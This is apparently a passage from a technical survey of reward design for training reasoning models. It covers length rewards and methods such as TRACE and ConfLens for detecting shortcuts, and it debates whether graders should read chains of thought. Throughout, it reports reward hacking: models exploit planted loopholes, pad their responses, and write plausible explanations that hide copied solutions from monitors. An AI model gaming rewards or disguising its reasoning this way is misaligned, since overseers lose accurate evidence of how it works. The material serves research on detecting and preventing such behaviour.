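| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% and 40%, and average accuracy rose slightly. The rise came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and engineering, while accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics tests. Any response without a boxed answer lost a full point of reward, so part of the gain on MMLU-STEM may come from giving a readable answer more often.

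*Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) used an explicit length reward based on comparing pairs of responses. A correct answer gains five points for each wrong answer in its group, and for each pair of correct answers, one point moves from the longer to the shorter. With eight responses in a group, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 30% shorter than without the length reward, and average accuracy was 49.8% instead of 49.4%. In the running example, though, the bare guess would still earn four points more than the full derivation.

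Later methods had similar results. Tan and colleagues cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7,591 tokens to 4,656 while accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO used 7,263 tokens and averaged only 0.2 points higher, at 71.3%. The gap was wider on difficult problems, at 2.3 and 2.8 points on the two AIME exams. ACOER also lost accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

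Yang and colleagues also trained on general instructions with no reference answers, using a judge model to compare responses. The chain of thought shrank to almost nothing, but the judge rated the responses about as highly as, or higher than, those of a model trained without the length reward. Either the tasks didn't need written reasoning or the judge couldn't detect its absence.

### Rewards for longer responses

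Some developers have tried the opposite, because successful reasoning models often write more as they improve. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, added a reward for length:

$$R = \frac{\ell}{L} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The model exploited the reward even though a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one. Responses grew longer, fewer of them finished within the length limit, and accuracy fell. Under the formula, a response to a question the model can't solve earns −0.9 if it uses a tenth of the available length and about 0 if it runs to the limit. Padding is therefore the best strategy on such questions, and a model that learns to pad may also do it on questions it could have solved.

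Chen and colleagues measured length and completion but not what the extra text contained, so it may have included real attempts as well as filler. They conclude that longer responses result from better performance rather than cause it. The penalty for repeated phrases in *Gazal-R1* addresses the crudest padding, but not varied text that does not advance the solution.

They also tried rewarding the use of words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", up to a limit of 20. This was the only method they tried for encouraging length that didn't noticeably harm performance. A model could still earn the reward by inserting those words without checking anything.

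### Accuracy is not soundness

Zhu and Li identify accuracy and token count as the two primary measures in research on shorter reasoning, and the studies described here rely on them. A model that is equally accurate with fewer tokens could have dropped redundant checks, or it could have replaced some derivations with guesses or remembered answers.

Guessing is less likely to succeed in open-ended mathematics, but a correct answer can still come from unsound reasoning. In the experiment by Mang and colleagues, 38% of an outcome-trained model's correct answers had unsound reasoning. A length reward could raise or lower that share without changing accuracy. Shorter derivations might lower it, since they have fewer places for an error. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk that "concise outputs mask brittle reasoning", and advise against relying on token savings alone in safety-critical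 uses.

Some newer benchmarks measure more than accuracy. Zhu and Li describe ICBench, which tests whether shortening makes a model less consistent, and Think-Bench, which identifies the steps that a solution can't omit. A missing essential step is direct evidence of a gap in the reasoning. Having people check a sample of correct answers before and after shortening would give even more direct evidence.

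### All four terms together

The four responses to the multiple-choice question show how the reward terms interact. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format, subtracts 1 point if the answer contradicts the reasoning, and subtracts 0.0005 per token if the answer is correct. All four responses have the required format.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Consistency | Conciseness | Total | Advantage |
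|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. States only that C fits best, answers C | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 | 1.09 | +1.10 |
| 1. Derives C, answers C | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.80 | +0.72 |
| 3. Argues for B, answers C | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |
| 4. Derives C, answers B | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.46 |

The bare guess ranks first, although developers have a good reason for each term. It is correct, readable, consistent and short.

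Without the length penalty, the guess and the full derivation would tie at 1.1, so any positive penalty per token puts the guess ahead. Over many questions the guess will sometimes be wrong, but the format and consistency terms add the same amount to both strategies, so they don't change the penalty at which the two earn the same reward.

Another reward that favours the derivation can offset part of the length penalty. The option-shuffling bonus gives the derivation an advantage of 0.1 if it states the content of option C, but a penalty above about 0.00017 per token would cancel that advantage. The ranking reward from Jia and colleagues scores the derivation 0.5 higher than the guess, which keeps it ahead until the penalty reaches about 0.00085 per token.

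## Checking the reasoning itself

The bare guess earns the highest combined reward because none of the four terms depends on whether the written reasoning helped to produce the answer. Yu and colleagues measured this contribution, called causal importance, by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. Two other methods use such cuts to identify individual responses in which the model took a shortcut.

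### How soon the model can earn the reward

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the premise that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Keep only the beginning of the reasoning, up to a chosen percentage.
2. Add the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model must answer at once.
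3. Sample several answers (five in mathematics) and average their rewards.
4. Repeat at other percentages and plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept.
5. Calculate the area under this curve.

If $f$ is the share kept and $\hat{R}$ is the reward used in training, loopholes included, the score is:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 E[\hat{R} \mid f]\, df$$

Suppose a model has to answer after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 give an area under the reward curve of about 0.28. Average rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.85, which means the model hardly needed its reasoning.

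To test the score, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models to exploit them.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Programming | The prompt contains a solution | Any program with the word "else" counts as correct |

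Problem 24 is to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube, and the answer is also 24. The model's reasoning reaches a wrong number and then changes to 24, which looks like ordinary self-correction. But when forced to answer early, the model already gives 24.

Another response gives the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf as 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 is the correct answer and the prompt had revealed it, so the response is a false positive.

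#### Comparison with models that read the reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, models that read a chain of thought for signs of cheating. They labelled a response as a shortcut if the model failed when given a wrong hint, or if its answer failed under a reward without the loophole. In one experiment, they mixed responses that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote with and without a hint in the prompt. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7.

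On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. The prompt had told the model not to cheat and to disclose if it used the solution, but the model wrote explanations that made the copied solution look like its own work.

The monitor also did badly when the reward accepted negative numbers. The model reasoned normally, then put a minus sign before its result. In one response it calculated 57,600 × 2 = 115,200 and answered −115,200. TRACE detected this because the model's early answers were already negative. But a consistency check like the one in *CLARITY* should also catch a final answer that differs from the calculation before it, so the monitor's poor performance partly reflects what it was set up to detect.

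Monitors did better when the model had to do a calculation to use the shortcut. If the prompt gave the hint as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model needed more training to learn to use it, and then had to write out the calculation, where the monitor could read it. Reading the reasoning and cutting it short therefore catch partly different shortcuts. Neither method works if the model skips its reasoning altogether, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model did when any program containing "else" earned the reward.

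### Confidence that rises too early

TRACE needs several complete answers at every cut and a way to score them, while ConfLens, introduced in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), needs only the model's probabilities. ConfLens looks for premature answer commitment, in which the model's confidence in its answer is already high early in the reasoning.

After each reasoning step, a program adds the marker that opens the answer and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each possible next token. Its confidence is the negative entropy of these probabilities:

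$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$C$ is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and it falls as the probability spreads over more tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, $C$ is about −0.17. Four equally likely tokens give −1.39. The score is the area under the curve of $C$ over the whole response, and a high score suggests a shortcut.

This measure depends only on the first token of the answer. That is enough when the answer is an option letter, but an answer in a programming task may begin with a bracket, which the model could predict without knowing the rest. Zhang and colleagues found shortcuts harder to detect in code with every method they tried, and they attribute this to the longer answers.

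They tested three kinds of shortcut on hard mathematics problems and on questions about short programs. A stated hint was the phrase "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. A disguised hint put the answer at the start of the prompt without comment. A biased reward accepted wrong answers if they were divisible by 5 in mathematics or contained the digit 2 in code. The models saw stated hints only when tested, but GRPO had trained them to exploit the other two shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores for responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the monitor.

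| Shortcut | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, biased reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, disguised hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, biased reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

These results also support TRACE, since a different team found that it beat a different monitor by a wide margin on the shortcuts learned in training. ConfLens was about as accurate as TRACE in mathematics and more accurate in code. It was also much faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics question compared with 3.82 for TRACE.

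The stated hints were much harder to detect. No method reached an F1 score of 0.67 on stated hints in code, which is what a detector would score by flagging every response if half were shortcuts. Results were similarly weak on a measure that doesn't depend on the detection threshold. ConfLens ranked a randomly chosen shortcut above a randomly chosen honest response 63.7% of the time in that setting, where chance is 50%.

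Zhang and colleagues also chose the thresholds for TRACE and ConfLens using labelled examples, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown shortcut. Wang and colleagues avoided the need for labels by using the model's average TRACE score before training as the threshold. Their method assumes that the model wasn't already using the loophole before training.

Simpler measures of confidence were unreliable. The probability of the correct answer ranked shortcuts above honest responses 94.7% of the time for disguised hints in mathematics, but only 10% of the time under the biased reward, because there the model was going to give a wrong answer. When asked whether its answer would pass, the model usually expressed less confidence after taking a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues compare this to deliberate underperformance, but the lower confidence may only reflect the weakness of its written argument.

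### Easy questions look like shortcuts

A competent model also shows early certainty on an easy question. If a strong model writes out the steps for multiplying 7 by 8, it will answer 56 wherever the program cuts the text. Its TRACE score will be 1, the maximum, although it exploited nothing. The score correctly indicates that the model didn't need the text, but it doesn't show whether that was because the question was easy or because the model used an exploit.

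Such false alarms could easily outnumber real shortcuts. Suppose 1,000 correct responses include 50 shortcuts and 300 honest answers to easy questions. If a detector flags 90% of the shortcuts, all the easy answers and 5% of the remaining 650 responses, only 45 of its roughly 378 flags, or 12%, will be shortcuts.

The experiments with planted loopholes used hard problems, so they reveal little about this rate in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to write long reasoning even for questions it could answer at once, which would raise its scores on all questions. They suggest measuring that rise on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but leave this to future work. They also saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers. On such questions, a high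 score could mean that the model either knew the answer or guessed it.

The problem will probably grow as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research showing that models better at predicting text before any reinforcement learning can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. A threshold set for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

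Removing the suspected hint can separate the two cases. A model that knows 7 × 8 will still answer 56 at once, while one that copied the problem number will not. But the developer has to know what to remove. Wang and colleagues tried to identify it by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. If developers use high scores to choose questions for inspection, a false alarm takes up only some of the inspector's time.

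The tests can also miss unsound reasoning. Like causal importance, a TRACE score doesn't depend on whether the steps are valid.

### Flawed steps with high scores

A developer can check validity by having a process reward model score each step, but these scores can also be exploited. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution states that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No number is both at least 5 and at most −5, yet the process reward model gave the step 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer.

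Song and colleagues attribute such errors to features of the text that have nothing to do with correctness, such as length, style and stock phrases. If the people or programs that labelled the training data tended to favour steps with these features, the process reward model will have learned to favour them too. Let $X$ be the reasoning, $Y$ its score and $Z$ an irrelevant feature. The corrected score averages over the values of $Z$ according to how common they are overall, whatever this particular text looks like:

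$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(X)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z = z]\, P(Z = z)$$

Suppose a flawed step written in a favoured style scores 0.9 but would score 0.3 without that style. A valid step written plainly scores 0.7 but would score 0.95 with the style. The flawed step has the higher raw score. If half of all steps use the style, the corrected score is the average of each step's two scores, which is 0.6 for the flawed step and 0.825 for the valid one.

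Song and colleagues changed how the style is represented inside the process reward model, because a program can't simply remove it from the text. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activations into separate features, on more than 190,000 reasoning steps. They looked for features that were unusually active or inactive on flawed steps with high scores, replaced those features' values with other values from the data, and averaged the resulting scores.

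They used the corrected scores to choose among possible next steps as a model wrote its solution, without training that model. Averaged over three models and two process reward models, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH competition problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

The correction changed individual scores only slightly, lowering those of flawed, highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average. A reduction of that size would leave the impossible inequality with a score of about 0.93. The selection method also doesn't prove that the features are irrelevant to correctness, since a feature could be more common in flawed steps for many reasons. And a model in training would have thousands of updates to find other features that raise the score.

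Reward models that score whole responses also have trouble with shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues gave two of them equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, half of each written using a hint. Among the responses that the reward models accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 points higher than the share without shortcuts in mathematics, and 7.15 points higher in code. They conclude that reward models favour shortcuts, but the same gap would appear if a reward model could recognize correct answers and couldn't tell which responses had used a hint. The share of honest responses among those accepted rose when each response that ConfLens had flagged included a sentence warning that the response probably didn't reflect how the model had decided.

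### A judge with a worked solution

A judge is more likely to notice a flaw in a response if it has a sound solution to compare it with. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 29,000 questions about images, roughly half of them mathematical. The judge, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, received the question, the response and a full reference solution with its reasoning, whereas an ordinary answer check would use only the final answer.

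In one false positive, the model correctly answered that a picture showed four horses. But according to Lu and colleagues, it had overlooked one horse and invented another, partly hidden behind a fence.

The judge gave such responses the same reward as wrong answers. If it rejected both the bare guess and the argument for B in the running example, only the full derivation would earn the reward. The derivation's advantage would be +1.73, and the other three responses would each get −0.58. Under an outcome reward, all three correct responses had an advantage of +0.58. If the judge accepted the bare guess but still rejected the argument for B, the guess and the derivation would each get +1.

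Stricter judging leaves more groups without a single accepted response, and GRPO learns nothing from those. ContextRL therefore gives the model another attempt:

1. The judge writes a report on the mistakes in each rejected response.
2. The model receives its old response and the report, and tries again.
3. The judge keeps new responses that are correct and don't mention the earlier attempt.
4. A program removes the old response and the report from the prompt, adds the new response to the group, and scales down the group's advantages.

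This produced an accepted response for 8.56% of the questions.

#### How many false positives it found

During one pass through the training data, the model generated about 230,000 responses, and the judge rejected 51% of them. About 20,600 of the rejected responses had the correct final answer but reasoning that Lu and colleagues classified as flawed. These made up 8.9% of all responses and, assuming every accepted response had the correct answer, about 15% of the responses with correct answers.

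The classification is fairly reliable. A response counted as flawed only if the judge and a 235-billion-parameter model both classified it that way, and when people checked 1,000 of these responses, they found errors or invented details in 95.8%. The count leaves out any flawed responses that the judge accepted, so the true number may be higher.

Lu and colleagues then gave models a set of these false positives and varied the other information the models received. The table shows the share of false positives each model rejected.

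| Information given | 32-billion-parameter judge | 235-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 46.25% | 51.25% |
| Final answer | 50.03% | 54.60% |
| Full solution | 81.98% | 82.12% |

A worked solution helped far more than a larger judge did. Judge size mattered a great deal in *CLARITY*, but the smallest judge there had only half a billion parameters.

The comparison favours the full solution, because the test set consists of responses that the 32-billion-parameter judge had already rejected when given that solution. The test therefore leaves out flaws that the judge missed even with the solution. The same judge, given the same kind of information again, accepted 18% of these responses, which is a little worrying. Every response in the test was flawed, so the results don't show how often the judge would reject a sound solution that used a different approach from the reference.

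The judge model also wrote the candidate reference solutions and chose the best one for each question, so the same error could appear in both the reference and the verdict.

#### What it did for accuracy

| Training | Perception tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.31% | 57.12% |
| GRPO | 64.25% | 58.17% |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 64.74% | 60.68% |
| ContextRL | 65.22% | 62.37% |

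ContextRL beat ordinary GRPO by 1.0 points on the perception tests and 4.2 on the reasoning tests, but part of that gain came from the second attempts. On a selection of eight tests, the full method averaged 66.67%. The average fell about 2 points, to 64.71%, when the judge received only the final answer without the worked solution, and about 1.5 points when the second attempts were removed. The worked solutions raised the score on We-Math, a test of visual mathematics, by 6.3 points but lowered it on DynaMath by 1.2.

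Another experiment suggests that false positives reduce accuracy modestly. Lu and colleagues trained copies of the model to imitate 50,000 responses, varying the share of false positives. Raising the share from zero to 30% lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points on We-Math and 1.6 on MathVista, and made almost no difference on a test of high-resolution images. Reinforcement learning could do more harm than imitation because it can amplify a shortcut over many updates. These tests also score only final answers, so they can't show how much the reasoning suffered.

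### Whether to grade the chain of thought

Training a model against a judge of its reasoning can change what the model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. This risk applies to rubrics, process rewards and ContextRL, and to the tests at the beginning of this section if a developer uses them as rewards. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a model to delay its shortcut until the reasoning is complete, but they haven't tested this.

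The objection matters most to developers who read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because its reasoning includes its intention to cheat. A judge that penalized such statements might remove them without stopping the cheating.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of such a training run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation and does not show that OpenAI already trains all its models this way.

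#### The case for keeping graders away

A chain of thought that no grader has read is more useful as evidence, because the model gained nothing by making it look good. Leaving it unread also requires no judge or reference solutions. Pachocki gives another reason for caution, which is that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains, so added pressure on that text may have more effect on later models.

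But reasoning can still be uninformative when no grader scores it. The rewards in the TRACE experiments depended only on the final answer or program, and the trained models still wrote plausible explanations that fooled the monitors. Answer-only training also made contradictions more common in *CLARITY*. Leaving the reasoning ungraded removes one source of pressure on the text but not the others, including any penalty on length.

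Its other drawback is that false positives keep earning the full reward. At the rate in ContextRL, they make up about one in seven correct answers.

#### The case for grading

Grading the reasoning makes most sense where people use the reasoning itself, as a student or a doctor might. They need an argument they can check, and a valid one helps them even if the model chose its answer before writing it. For safety monitoring, however, a clumsy but accurate record of how the model reached its answer is more useful than a valid argument written afterwards.

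The gain in accuracy is small, at about 2 points for the worked solutions in ContextRL, and it requires a 32-billion-parameter model to read every response. Whether it justifies the loss of evidence depends on what the trained model can do. A small model that answers exam questions can't do much damage, and perhaps nobody is monitoring its reasoning anyway. But for an agent that can run programs and reach other computers, a warning that it is about to misbehave seems more valuable than two points of accuracy.

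#### Ways to avoid the choice

A developer can grade an explanation in the final response without grading the chain of thought. The guideline, as The Indian Express describes it, doesn't rule this out. Grading the explanation may still put some training pressure on the chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both texts.

Tests of reasoning can also guide repairs to the training data. After TRACE scores pointed to the problem numbers, the obvious remedy was to delete them, which puts no training pressure on the reasoning text. Finding such flaws doesn't require checking every response. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, running TRACE on all 230,000 responses in ContextRL one at a time would take about ten days, while a sample of 1,000 would take about an hour.

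Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward for the chain of thought that uses neither a judge nor labels. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the model's output $Y$:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H$ is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that ConfLens uses. An extra stage of training applied the reward to three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The causes were compression of the reasoning, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases, so some of the damage from rewards for brevity or pleasing a judge may be reversible.

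Informative reasoning can still be unsound. Suppose a model chooses B half the time and C half the time on the question about itchy eyes. Its uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69. A sentence that names the drug in option B removes all of that uncertainty, so by this formula the one-sentence response about ketotifen is as informative as any derivation could be.
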